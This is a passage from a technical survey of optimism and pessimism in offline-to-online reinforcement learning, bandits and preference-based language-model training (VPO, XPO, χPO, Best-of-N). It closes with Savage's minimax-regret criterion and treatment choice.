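Sentenac and colleagues simulated this behaviour with 20 arms and 2,000 records, 200 for each of the first ten arms and none for the rest. In one problem, the recorded arms have a mean of 0.5 and the others 0.25, so the old data contain the best arms. LCB beat UCB over both 200 and 2,000 rounds. In the other problem, one of the unrecorded arms has a mean of 0.75. LCB never found it and lost 0.25 per round, yet it still beat UCB over 200 rounds because UCB spent rounds trying the other unrecorded arms. Over 2,000 rounds, UCB won by a wide margin. OTO began by exploring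 in all four cases. It ran out of budget and switched to LCB in the three that favoured LCB, but never switched in the fourth. When OTO did not know the horizon, its caution led to larger losses in the fourth case, because it kept returning to LCB at the shorter horizons it assumed along the way.

A second experiment used real records of advertisements shown on mobile phones. The arms were models that predict which advertisement a user will click, and the old data came from running one of these models. The logs contained only advertisements that this model had selected, so they were misleading about the other models. The model that best predicted the logs had an error of 0.566 on them, against 0.666 for the model already in use, but on an unbiased sample the errors were 0.640 and 0.394. When one of the new models really was better, LCB earned more over 3,000 rounds and UCB earned more over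 300,000. With α at 0.3 or 1, OTO came close to the better of the two in every setting, and choosing the model that best predicted the logs always did worse.

### Earning the budget first

OTO needs a separate estimate for each arm, which is impractical with thousands of arms. *Offline-to-Online Learning in Linear Bandits* (Chandak, Kitamura and Tan, 2026) extends the idea to arms whose rewards depend on d shared unknown numbers, so a record of one arm also carries information about others.

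Their algorithm, LinOtO, has to build up its budget as it goes, whereas OTO with a known horizon counts the allowance for future rounds from the start and so explores early. LinOtO sets a baseline slightly below the lower bound of the safest arm in the old data, then adds up the current lower bounds of all the arms it has pulled and subtracts the baseline once per round. If the total would stay positive after an optimistic pull, it makes that pull. Otherwise it pulls the pessimistic arm, whose lower bound exceeds the baseline by at least a fixed margin. If the margin is 0.05 and the optimistic arm's lower bound is 0.5 below the baseline, about ten pessimistic pulls offset one exploratory pull. As the agent learns, the lower bounds of good arms rise above the baseline, and pulling them no longer uses up the budget.

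Chandak and colleagues prove that LinOtO's regret against the best arm has the same order as that of the linear version of UCB, plus a term that, apart from logarithmic factors, does not grow with the horizon. Measured against the average reward in the old data, its regret has the same order as that of the linear version of LCB. The second result depends on the safest arm being almost as good as the average record, and their bound on how far it can fall short is loose. For 20 unknown numbers and 100 records, the default in their experiments, the bound is about 16, although they assume that mean rewards lie between 0 and 1. Reducing the bound to 0.1 would take about 2.5 million records.

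The experiments are more encouraging, though each used only five runs. With 100 arms and records of ten inferior ones, LinOtO stayed close to LCB over 1,000 rounds. Over 8,000 rounds, it began to explore, and its regret levelled off like UCB's while LCB's kept rising linearly. When the records included the best arm, LCB did best, and LinOtO and UCB had slightly higher regret because they explored.

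### When old and new data together beat either alone

In a Markov decision process, an agent with old data can follow the policy that produced them, explore from scratch, or do some of each. Xie and colleagues asked whether a mixture can find a good policy in fewer episodes than the better of the two pure methods. In their setting, the agent knows a reference policy and may run it or any other policy, and every episode counts towards the total. With S states, A actions, H steps per episode and a permitted error of ε, the costs are, up to constants and logarithms and for small enough ε,

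- H³SC*/ε² episodes for running the reference policy and then learning pessimistically,
- H³SA/ε² episodes for optimistic exploration that ignores the reference policy.

Here C* is the coverage coefficient of data from the reference policy. Xie and colleagues prove that when C* is at least 2, every algorithm needs on the order of

H³S × min(C*, A) / ε²

episodes on some problem. Mixing the methods therefore cannot improve on the better one in the worst case, except by a constant or logarithmic factor.

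The proof uses a family of problems in which each state at each step is a separate bandit. Suppose there are ten actions, the best action is always among the first four, and the reference policy picks evenly among those four, so C* is 4. Knowing the reference policy rules out six actions but doesn't show which of the other four is best, so any algorithm still has to test all four in every state. Running the reference policy already does this, so a cleverer exploration method doesn't help.

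Li, Zhan and colleagues, in *Reward-agnostic Fine-tuning* (2023), obtain a gain by allowing the old data to have gaps. They let the dataset miss a fraction σ of the optimal policy's visits and define C*(σ) as the coverage coefficient for the rest. For small enough ε, their algorithm succeeds if the old and new episodes together number on the order of H³S × C*(σ)/ε², and the new episodes alone number on the order of

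H³SA × min(Hσ, 1) / ε².

Hσ is the average number of times per episode that the optimal policy visits a pair missing from the data. Suppose episodes last 20 steps, there are ten actions, and one in a thousand of the optimal policy's visits is to a missing pair, so that Hσ is 0.02. If C*(σ) is 2 and there are enough old episodes, the agent needs a fiftieth as many new episodes as it would if it explored from scratch. Counting the old episodes too, it needs a fifth as many. A purely offline method has no guarantee here if the missing pairs never appear in the data.

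Their algorithm first estimates which states different policies reach. It then collects new data with two policies, one that imitates the old data and one that explores what the old data lack. Finally, it runs a pessimistic offline algorithm on the combined dataset. It needs no rewards until this last stage, so the same data could be used for several goals.

The two results are compatible because the worst-case problems in the first have the same coverage ratio in every state, so leaving out a small fraction of visits does not lower C*. The gain arises when coverage is good almost everywhere and bad in a few places. Suppose there are ten actions, and C* is 50 because of a few rare pairs but falls to 2 without them. The worst-case theorem allows for problems with a C* of 50 that take as many episodes as exploring from scratch, but this problem takes far fewer. Xie and colleagues give their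 own example, in which the reference policy is good only for the early steps. Their algorithm follows it through those steps and then explores optimistically. With 20 steps, ten actions, and a reference policy with a coefficient of 2 for the first 18 steps, the algorithm needs less than a fifth as many episodes as exploring from scratch, ignoring constants.

Li, Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee applies only at very large sample sizes and that their method may need too much computation for large problems. Tan and Xu (2024), in *A Natural Extension To Online Algorithms For Hybrid RL With Limited Coverage*, use a simpler method. They give an optimistic online algorithm the old data at the start. Its confidence intervals are already narrow where the old data are plentiful, so it explores mainly where data are scarce. Their regret bound against the optimal policy splits the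 state-action pairs into a well-covered part and a remainder, and holds for the best possible split, which the algorithm doesn't need to know. This simpler method has a looser bound, which with finitely many states can exceed the best possible one by a factor of H²SA, or 1,200 for ten steps, six states and two actions.

### Which old data help

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Augmenting Online RL with Offline Data is All You Need*, divide the work between the two attitudes in time. The agent pools all its data and follows the policy with the highest upper bound while it is collecting more. At the end, if it has to recommend one policy, it picks the one with the highest lower bound. With N₀ old episodes and N₁ new ones, the recommended policy falls short of the optimum by an amount of order

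1 / √(N₀/C + N₁),

where C measures how much harder it is to evaluate the optimal policy from the old data than to evaluate the policy that produced them. If C is 4, then 10,000 old episodes are worth 2,500 new ones.

The regret during learning has a similar formula, but C then refers to inferior policies instead of the optimal one. The best old data for recommending a policy are therefore not the best for reducing regret. In the bandit case, Sentenac and colleagues prove that UCB pulls an inferior arm with gap Δ at most about 2 ln(K/δ)/Δ² times, minus the number of old records of that arm. Each of those records saves the agent one pull of the inferior arm, but records of the best arm don't reduce the regret bound, because pulling the best arm adds no regret. A hospital that wants to spare its future patients from inferior treatments would benefit from records of failed treatments, but it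 needs records of the best treatment if it wants to publish one reliable recommendation.

### Exploring without explicit optimism

Some methods combine old and new data without computing any confidence bounds. *Hybrid RL* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) introduced one such method, Hybrid Q-learning, or Hy-Q. It alternates between fitting a value function to all the data, old and new, and collecting more data by taking whichever action has the highest estimated value.

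Old data that cover a good policy keep this greedy rule from giving up the best action after one unlucky trial. Suppose the old data contain 1,000 records of the best arm and one lucky record of each of several others. The greedy agent tries the other arms, gets lower rewards than their records suggested, and returns to the best arm. A few bad results there barely change the arm's average because it is based on so many records. The agent thus uses new data to correct values that are too high and old data to correct values that are too low. *The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) likewise argues that old data reduce the need for optimism and new data reduce the need for pessimism.

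Hy-Q's main advantage is computational. Optimism and pessimism both require the agent to search a set of plausible value functions, which is often intractable with large state spaces, while Hy-Q needs only ordinary regression. However, its guarantee requires the old data to cover a high-quality policy. Tan and Xu point out that an agent with such data doesn't need to explore unseen state-action pairs. But if the best arm is missing from the data, a greedy agent may never try it. According to *The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning*, the error bound for methods like Hy-Q is also statistically worse than the bounds for purely online or purely offline learning.

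Song and colleagues tested Hy-Q on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which rewards are so rare that random exploration seldom finds any. They gave it one of three datasets of 100,000 recorded steps, taken from an expert or from a mixture of expert and random play. Hy-Q learned nearly ten times faster than an online method designed for this game. CQL, which used the same datasets but collected no new data, failed on all three. Copying the recorded actions worked reasonably well except when half of them were random, in which case it failed too.

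### Why fine-tuned networks get worse at first

To make this transition in deep reinforcement learning, researchers usually pretrain a policy and a critic on old data, often with a pessimistic method, and then *fine-tune* them by letting the agent act and learn online. Performance often drops when fine-tuning starts.

One explanation is that the pretrained critic's values are too low. Suppose the pretrained policy earns 60 per episode, but the critic, after pessimistic training, values the policy's actions at 20. If the agent then tries an inferior action that earns 40, that action looks much better than the usual ones, so the policy shifts towards it and performance falls. The critic may have ranked familiar actions correctly, but the scale of its values did not match the rewards the agent now receives.

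Calibrated Q-learning (Cal-QL; Nakamoto et al., 2023) corrects the scale of the values during pretraining. It keeps CQL's penalty on unfamiliar actions but stops lowering their values once they reach the value of a reference policy, such as the one that produced the data. In the example, the values would stay at or above about 60, so an action that earns 40 would look worse by comparison. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the result as conservative values better suited to fine-tuning.

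Values can also be too low without an explicit penalty. *Critic-Free Pretraining for Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning* (2026) considers pretraining methods that have none. If most of the recorded episodes went badly, a critic that learns from its own estimates of later states spreads the low returns back to earlier states. The paper proposes pretraining only the policy and starting fine-tuning with a new critic. In the experiments, the new critic's values rose quickly and became more accurate, while a reused critic's values stayed low throughout. This supports the view that old critics carry a lasting bias. However, the paper assumes that offline training causes this bias, and the comparison doesn't separate pessimism from other errors that a reused critic might carry over.

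Another remedy is to discard the old data. Many fine-tuning methods keep training on them, which stabilises learning but also biases the critic towards what the old policy did. WSRL (Zhou, Peng and colleagues, 2025) first runs the pretrained policy for a short time to collect new data, without updating the policy or the critic, and then trains on new data alone. The data from this first phase come from situations that the pretrained policy reaches, which helps the critic to correct its scale once training starts.

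### Choosing the degree of optimism during fine-tuning

These remedies all produce one policy with one degree of caution. *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the right degree depends on the task the agent will face. The experimenters used a learned model of the environment to pretrain several policies. The most optimistic policy pursued the highest predicted reward, and the most pessimistic one avoided states where the model was uncertain. After fine-tuning, the pessimistic policy did best when the online task matched the old data, but the optimistic one did best when the experimenters changed the physics and the rewards.

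The method, HiP3, therefore pretrains a pool of policies with different trade-offs and chooses among them later. Before fine-tuning, it tries the policies on the new task and keeps the most promising ones. At each step during fine-tuning, a bandit algorithm uses the current state to calculate an upper confidence bound on the immediate reward from following each policy, and the policy with the highest bound acts. Only that policy then learns from the result, using a standard training objective. The optimism affects only which policy acts, much as Optimistic Actor-Critic put its optimism into a separate exploration policy.

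The table gives average scores on three simulated robots after 100,000 online steps on the original tasks. A random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100. AWAC is an older fine-tuning method. MBPO learns from scratch, without old data, using a model of the environment.

| Source of the old data | AWAC | Cal-QL | MBPO | HiP3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 19.8 | 9.9 | 71.9 | 74.7 |
| Half-trained policy | 74.7 | 72.0 | 71.9 | 91.1 |
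| Training history of such a policy | 36.5 | 76.1 | 71.9 | 95.7 |
| Half-trained policy and expert | 107.3 | 104.8 | 71.9 | 92.9 |

How much pretraining helped depended heavily on the data. With expert episodes in the dataset, AWAC and Cal-QL beat both other methods. With random data, they did far worse than an agent that had never seen the data, which suggests they had trouble moving away from what they had learned. On the changed tasks, Cal-QL averaged 44.3, MBPO 59.4 and HiP3 77.3. In a harder version with larger changes, HiP3 averaged 66.1 and WSRL 52.9.

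Part of HiP3's lead probably comes from its learned model, which MBPO also has and the other fine-tuning methods in the table lack. Two further tests better isolate the effect of the pool of policies. HiP3 with a single policy scored lower than the full method on all twelve changed tasks. On four of these tasks, a pool built with five fixed weights on the uncertainty penalty averaged 62.6, while HiP3's own pool averaged 82.1. HiP3 also gains extra experience from its initial trials on the new task, but replacing them with estimates from the old data only lowered its average on those four tasks to 78.4.

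Like earlier methods, HiP3 still gets worse at the start of fine-tuning, so choosing among degrees of pessimism has not removed the drop. No single method is best in every setting. *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* treats the choice of algorithm as a learning problem and uses part of the online budget to find out which pretrained policies will perform best after fine-tuning.

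## Optimism and pessimism in training language models from preferences

Developers often train language models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers use these comparisons to fit a *reward model*, which gives each answer a numerical score. They then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. This training is a contextual bandit problem, with the prompt as the situation and every possible answer as an arm. The comparisons cover only a tiny fraction of the possible answers, so the reward model can be badly wrong about unusual ones. Training pushes the language model towards answers whose scores are too high, and the true quality of its answers can then fall while their scores keep rising.

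The usual safeguard is to maximize the expected reward minus β times the *KL divergence*, which measures how far the language model has moved from the *reference model*, the same model before this training. The divergence is the average of ln(new probability / reference probability) over the new model's answers.

The earlier arguments favour pessimism when the set of comparisons is fixed, and optimism when the language model can generate new answers for people or another model to compare. But both attitudes usually rely on confidence intervals, which are very hard to compute for a large neural network.

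### One objective with two signs

Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, avoid confidence intervals by changing how they fit the reward model. Their method, VPO, chooses the reward model r that minimises

misfit(r) − s × α × J*(r).

The misfit is the negative log-likelihood of the comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model. This model assumes that people prefer one answer to another with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)), where the gap is the first answer's reward minus the second's. J*(r) is the highest value that any language model could attain if r were correct, counting the KL penalty. The positive number α sets the weight of J*. The sign s is +1 when the agent collects new comparisons and −1 when the data are fixed. The positive sign favours reward models with a high J*.

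Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, the reference model gives B 10% of the time, and no comparison in the data involves B. A reward model that puts B 2 points above A then fits the data as well as one that puts it 2 points below. If A's reward is 0 and β is 1, J* is 0.49 for the first reward model and −0.09 for the second. With s = +1, VPO picks the first, and the resulting language model gives B 45% of the time. With s = −1, VPO picks the second, and the language model gives B 1.5% of the time.

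Fixing A's reward at 0 is necessary because comparisons measure only differences between rewards. Adding 100 to every reward would leave the misfit unchanged but raise J* by 100. Cen and colleagues therefore require answers from a chosen *calibration model* to have an average reward of zero.

VPO needs no separate reward model because it builds on *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a 2023 method that computes rewards from the language model's own probabilities. Under the KL penalty, the best language model for r gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times e^(r/β). Any language model therefore implies a reward of β ln(new probability / reference probability) for each answer, up to a constant for each prompt. With this reward substituted into the objective, the J* term lowers the probabilities of the calibration model's answers in optimistic training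 and raises them in pessimistic training. In the example, A's probability goes from 90% to 55% with optimism and to 98.5% with pessimism.

For rewards that are linear in known features, Cen and colleagues prove that online regret against the best KL-penalised value grows as √T over T rounds, up to logarithmic factors. With a fixed set of N comparisons, the loss shrinks as 1/√N if the set has good coverage. The online bound includes a factor of e^(2C + C/β), where C limits the size of the reward parameters. With C = 1 and β = 0.1, this factor is about 160,000.

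The pessimistic version of VPO was more accurate than DPO on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, for all three models tested (two Llama 2 chat models and Flan-T5-XL). DPO's accuracy dropped sharply after 1,000 training steps, while VPO's held steady.

### Exploring beyond the reference model

The simplest way to use new feedback is *online DPO*, which alternates between DPO training and collecting comparisons of the current model's own answers. It explores only through the randomness of those answers. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) proves that this method can fail even with only two possible answers, if the reference model rarely gives the better one. In some cases with β = 0.01, there is a fixed positive probability that every model from the first 134,000 rounds falls at least 1/8 short of the optimum. With β = 0.005, the same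 is true of the first 36 billion rounds.

Their algorithm, XPO, compares one answer from the current model with one from the reference model in each round. It then minimises

DPO misfit + α × (sum of ln π over the reference answers so far),

where π is the probability that the new model gives an answer. The added term lowers the probability of the reference model's answers, so other answers become more likely unless the comparisons count against them. This is close to optimistic VPO with the reference model as the calibration model.

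To come within ε of the best KL-penalised value, XPO needs on the order of

(V + R)² × e^(4R) × C × ln M / ε²

comparisons, up to logarithmic factors. R is the maximum reward, V limits the rewards that the candidate language models can imply, and M is the number of candidates. C is the *coverability* coefficient, which measures how well the best possible single distribution of answers would cover every candidate. With two answers it is at most 2, because an even split covers both, however rarely the reference model gives one of them. XPO therefore avoids the exponential dependence on 1/β that defeats online DPO.

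The proof assumes that the best model is among the candidates, that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that each action has a predictable effect on the state. The last assumption holds for text, where choosing a word simply adds it to the answer. The proof also assumes that training finds the exact minimum, although the objective is not convex and probably becomes harder to minimise as β shrinks.

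The factor e^(4R) is about 485 million for R = 5. It arises because large reward gaps are hard to measure from comparisons. People prefer the better answer 99.3% of the time at a gap of 5 and 99.8% at a gap of 6, so telling these gaps apart takes many comparisons. Xie and colleagues call this dependence intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model, but *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) presents an algorithm that avoids it by basing exploration on preferences instead of rewards.

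### How much deliberate exploration has gained

In experiments, optimism has added little to ordinary online training. The table gives scores after three rounds of training, with and without the optimistic term. Cen and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B with VPO, and Xie and colleagues trained a version of Llama-3-8B with XPO. AlpacaEval 2.0, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard test chat answers, and GSM8K tests school mathematics.

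| Model and benchmark | Before training | DPO, three rounds | With optimism, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 8.01 | 22.19 | 22.15 |
| Zephyr-7B, MT-Bench | 5.30 | 7.46 | 7.61 |
| Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 9.08 | 27.33 | 29.35 |
| Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard | 9.4 | 24.9 | 27.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 73.46 | 72.93 | 75.97 |

On the chat benchmarks, nearly all the improvement comes from preference training itself. VPO scored 22.53 on AlpacaEval after one round, against 20.53 for DPO, but its lead was gone by the third round. The DPO scores also came from an earlier paper. Xie and colleagues warn that changing the random seed can shift scores on both of their chat benchmarks by three or four points, more than XPO's lead.

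Optimism may be unnecessary in many of these problems. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that, with a KL penalty, regret grows only logarithmically if the agent acts on its current estimates. This matches earlier bounds for optimistic methods, and in experiments greedy sampling did about as well as more elaborate methods. The KL penalty itself forces some exploration by keeping every answer's probability at or above e^(−R/β) times its reference probability. That fraction is 37% for R = β = 1, but practically zero for R = 1 and β = 0.01. The logarithmic bound applies to a fixed β as the number of rounds grows, so it is compatible with the failure of online DPO at small β.

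The optimistic term may also fail to direct exploration where it is needed, because it lowers the probability of the calibration model's answers regardless of how often anyone has compared them. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) proves that existing bonuses, including VPO's, can fail to produce optimistic exploration under a KL penalty, and derives a condition under which a bonus avoids this failure.

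Other researchers have added exploration bonuses when training on problems whose answers a program can check. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists many variants, including UCB-style bonuses for outcomes, bonuses for uncertainty in the model's choices, and bonuses for answers with a new meaning. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (2025) adapts the standard bonus from linear bandits. It describes each answer by numbers from the model's internal activity and gives a larger bonus to answers unlike earlier ones. If those numbers only identified the arm, the bonus would be about 1/√n after n pulls, much like UCB's.

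Such bonuses can also distract from the task. *CDE* (2025) rewards a language model for answers to which the model itself assigns low probability, but caps the bonus at a fraction of the task reward because an uncapped bonus can make training unstable. If the cap is a third, a correct answer worth 1 can earn a bonus of at most 0.33.

### A penalty that grows with the reward model's error

The KL penalty works as a mild form of pessimism, since the reward model is most reliable on answers that the reference model often gives. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) show in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that this penalty is too weak. Suppose the reference model gives an answer once in 1,000 times, and the reward model overrates that answer by 1 but rates all others correctly. The reward model's mean squared error on the reference model's answers is only 0.001. A language model that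 always gives the overrated answer has a KL divergence of ln 1,000 = 6.9. With β = 0.05 the penalty is 0.35, which is less than the false gain of 1.

The *chi-squared divergence* depends on the ratio of probabilities instead of its logarithm. Let C be the average, over the new model's answers, of the new probability divided by the reference probability, which is 1,000 here. The divergence is (C − 1)/2, or about 500, so the penalty is 25. If ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on the reference answers, its average error on the new model's answers is at most √(C × ε²). A penalty that grows with C therefore follows the possible error more closely than the KL penalty does.

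Their algorithm, χPO, changes one line of DPO. The implied reward becomes

β × (new probability / reference probability + ln(new probability / reference probability)).

Huang, Zhan and colleagues illustrate the effect with an example that has four possible answers. The reference model gives a safe answer, worth 0.5, half the time. It gives each of two rare answers once in 2,000 times, and one of these is worth 1 and the other 0. Otherwise it gives an answer worth 0. The only uncertainty is which rare answer is worth 1. In 1,000 comparisons, there is a 14% chance that neither rare answer appears, and the fitted rewards may then favour the wrong one. If they do, and β is 0.05, DPO gives the rare answer worth 0 96% of the time, while χPO gives it 0.5% of the time and almost always gives the safe answer. A larger β would help DPO here, but Huang, Zhan and colleagues construct another example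 in which no β works well.

Pessimistic VPO also fails in the four-answer example. The highest attainable value is the same under both candidate reward functions, so penalising J* doesn't favour either. Their average would be the cautious choice, because it assigns 0.5 to both rare answers, but it isn't one of the candidates. Existing guarantees for this kind of pessimism require the candidates to include such averages, which is unrealistic for language models. The optimistic version has guarantees without this condition.

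χPO's loss relative to any chosen language model depends on how well the data cover that model, not on coverage of every candidate. The best β depends on that coverage, which is usually unknown. The guarantee also needs preferences to follow from a single reward. If people can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no algorithm can guarantee a good result just because the data cover the best policy.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won, averaged over three runs:

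| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

With DPO's standard settings (β = 0.05 and one pass), the difference between χPO and DPO is within the margin of error. χPO's benefit is that it still works when training is too long or the penalty is too weak.

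### Picking the best of many answers

A developer can also use a reward model without further training. *Best-of-N* generates N answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is bad but scores higher than every good answer. The chance of returning a bad answer is then 1% with N = 10, 63% with N = 1,000 and 99.97% with N = 8,192. The same selection effect favours lucky arms in fixed data.

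Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound the loss relative to any chosen way of answering. Up to constant factors, it is at most

R × C × ln(R/ε) / N + ε√N,

where R is the maximum reward, ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on the language model's answers, and C measures how well those answers cover the chosen alternative. More samples reduce the first term because a good answer is more likely to be among them, but they raise the second because misleading answers are too. Even with the best N, the loss can be of order ε^(2/3), while the lowest achievable loss is of order ε. For ε = 0.001, ignoring constants and coverage, these are 0.01 and 0.001.

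Their alternative applies the chi-squared penalty when selecting an answer. It calculates a threshold λ at which the average of max(0, score − λ) over the N scores equals β. It then goes through the answers and accepts each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds λ. Suppose half of all answers are good and score 0.8, one in 1,000 is bad but scores 1, and the rest score 0.2. With β = 0.1, the threshold is about 0.6. A misleading answer exceeds the threshold by twice as much as a good one, but good answers are 500 times as common, so the method returns a misleading one only 0.4% of the time. Increasing N makes this figure more exact without raising it. With a well-chosen β and enough samples, the loss is of order √(C × ε²), which no method can improve on by more than a constant factor.

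Huang, Block and colleagues tested both methods on Phi-3-Mini with up to 8,192 answers per question. On GSM8K with the weakest of four reward models, Best-of-N reduced accuracy by 5.6% relative to the model's ordinary answers, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, Best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. On MATH, a harder set of problems, the pessimistic method's average gain was higher with three of the four reward models, but many of the differences were not statistically significant. The comparison favours the pessimistic method, because it uses the best β for each case while Best-of-N keeps N at 8,192. Huang, Block and colleagues suggest that the gap is small because answers to these tasks are scored only as right or wrong. Their theory predicts that Best-of-N with a well-chosen N is nearly optimal under such scoring.

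## Minimising worst-case regret instead of maximising worst-case value

Pessimism limits the harm that misleading evidence can do, but it gives an agent no reason to look for better evidence. Leonard Savage thought this fault serious enough to rule out maximin throughout statistics. He was criticising Abraham Wald, who had built a general theory of statistical decisions around a worst-case rule. *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011) recounts that Savage first raised the objection when he reviewed Wald's 1950 book. The best-known version is in *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972), first published in 1954.

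### Savage's ladder

A person about to use a ladder does not know whether it is defective. Throwing it away and buying a new one is worth −1 in either case. Using it is worth 1 if it is sound and −10 if it is defective, because the person is injured. The lower half of the table shows each act's regret, which is how much less it is worth than the better act in the same state.

| | Ladder defective | Ladder sound |
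|---|---|---|
| Payoff of replacing it | −1 | −1 |
| Payoff of using it | −10 | 1 |
| Regret of replacing it | 0 | 2 |
| Regret of using it | 9 | 0 |

Maximin recommends a new ladder, which seems reasonable, but it recommends the same even when a free test gives the right verdict 95% of the time. Someone who follows the test will occasionally use a defective ladder, so their expected payoff if the ladder is defective is −1.45, whereas replacing the ladder regardless of the test guarantees −1. The maximin agent would ignore even a test that was right 99.99% of the time. A perfect test would make the agent indifferent between using and ignoring it, but still unwilling to pay anything for it. Savage called maximin "utterly untenable for statistics".

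He proposed applying the worst-case rule to the lower half of the table and choosing the act whose largest regret is smallest. (He preferred the word "loss", because he thought "regret" too emotional.) Like Wald, he let the agent randomise between acts. Without a test, the agent does best by using the old ladder with probability 2/11, which gives an expected regret of 1.64 in either state. Following the 95% test cuts the largest expected regret to 0.45, and following a "sound" verdict only 85% of the time cuts it to 0.38. The test is worth up to 1.25 units to the agent.

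Minimising worst-case regret and maximising worst-case value lead to the same choice when the best available payoff is zero in every state, because regret is then the payoff with its sign reversed. Wald regarded such problems as typical. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people still sometimes confuse the two criteria, although they agree only in special cases.

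### What the subtraction removes

Another of Savage's examples shows why information has value under the regret criterion. An agent is given three coins, either two pennies and a dime or two dimes and a penny, and must guess the denomination of the odd one out. A wrong guess costs 8. The agent may first pay 1 to look at one coin. Whatever it guesses, it also pays a tax of 10 if the odd coin is a penny and receives a bonus of 20 if it is a dime.

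A maximin agent guesses "penny" without looking. Its worst possible payoff is then −10, and nothing it could learn would improve that, because the tax is due whenever the odd coin is a penny. The tax makes these cases so bad that the agent's choice depends only on them.

Regret counts only the part of the outcome that the decision affects. It leaves out the tax and the bonus, since even an agent that knew the answer would pay one or receive the other. An agent that guesses by tossing a fair coin has an expected regret of 4. If it instead pays to look at one coin chosen at random and guesses the opposite denomination, it is wrong a third of the time, and its expected regret is 1 + 8/3, or about 3.7, so looking is the better choice.

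In the two-armed problem, the case p = 0.1 plays the part of the tax, because maximin judges every policy by that case. Measured against always pulling the better arm, with p fixed but unknown, the policies rank quite differently:

| Policy over 100 rounds | Lowest expected total | Largest expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| Always pull the known arm | 50 | 40 |
| Always pull the unknown arm | 10 | 40 |
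| Toss a coin once and keep to one arm | 30 | 20 |
| Trial rule (ten pulls, keep after six successes) | 46.0 | 4.0 |

The coin toss halves the largest regret by hedging, without any learning. The rest of the improvement comes from what the agent learns in the ten trial pulls. The agent reduces its largest regret by 36 in exchange for a guarantee that is 4 lower.

The trial rule's regret is largest at p = 0.1, because of the trial pulls. It has a second peak of 3.4 near p = 0.63, where the agent sometimes gives up an arm slightly better than the known one. Balancing the two kinds of error lowers the largest regret to 3.7, if the agent makes nine trial pulls and keeps the arm after five successes.

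The design of the trial matters more with longer horizons. Over a million rounds, an agent that makes 1,000 trial pulls and requires 600 successes can have a regret of about 72,000, because it usually rejects an arm with p = 0.58. If it requires only 500 successes, its largest regret is below 3,000, but maximin gives no basis for choosing between the two trials.

### The dispute over ignored evidence

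Savage believed his objection applied only to maximin. Parmigiani (1992), in *Minimax, Information and Ultrapessimism*, showed that an agent using minimax regret can also ignore relevant evidence, and gave an example in which it does so but an agent using maximin does not. He also proved that for every table of payoffs or regrets with at least three states, there is some experiment that a worst-case agent would ignore.

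A variant of the two-armed problem shows how this can happen. The agent will pull one arm once, and p is 0.9, 0.7 or 0.1. A test can reveal whether p is 0.7 but cannot distinguish the other two values. Without the test, the agent's best policy is to toss a coin, with an expected regret of 0.2 if p is 0.9 or 0.1 and 0.1 if p is 0.7. With the test, the agent can avoid all regret when p is 0.7 but still has to toss a coin otherwise. The largest expected regret stays at 0.2, so the agent won't give up even a tiny amount of reward to take the test, although it could show which arm is better.

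Sadler (2015), in *Minimax and the value of information*, replied that the two criteria are still not equally bad. In some problems no experiment has any value to a maximin agent, whereas a minimax-regret agent always values some experiment, at least a hypothetical one. The simplest candidate is a perfect test, which reduces the largest regret to zero and is therefore worth up to the amount of regret it removes. In the ladder example, a perfect test is worth up to 1.64 units under minimax regret and nothing under maximin.

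Sadler also pointed out that a Bayesian agent declines some relevant experiments. Suppose such an agent gives p = 0.9 a probability of 99% and p = 0.1 a probability of 1%, and may buy one sample before committing to an arm. A failure would lower the 99% to about 92%, which isn't enough to change its choice, so it won't buy the sample. Declining a relevant experiment therefore doesn't by itself show that a criterion is bad. However, the regret agent in the example differs from this Bayesian because it declines a test that could change its decision.

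### Choosing a treatment from a sample

Economists have studied the same contrast in *treatment choice*, where a planner uses data from a sample to decide how to treat a population. Suppose the current treatment cures half of all patients, and a new one cures an unknown fraction p between 0 and 1. In a trial of 1,000 patients, the new treatment cures 900.

A maximin planner keeps the current treatment, because any rule that would adopt the new treatment after some results has some chance of adopting it when p is 0.4, and so guarantees less than 0.5. An LCB agent with the same data would switch, because the lower end of its 95% interval is about 0.86. LCB uses the data to discard values of p that fit badly, whereas maximin evaluates each complete rule at every p that was possible before the trial.

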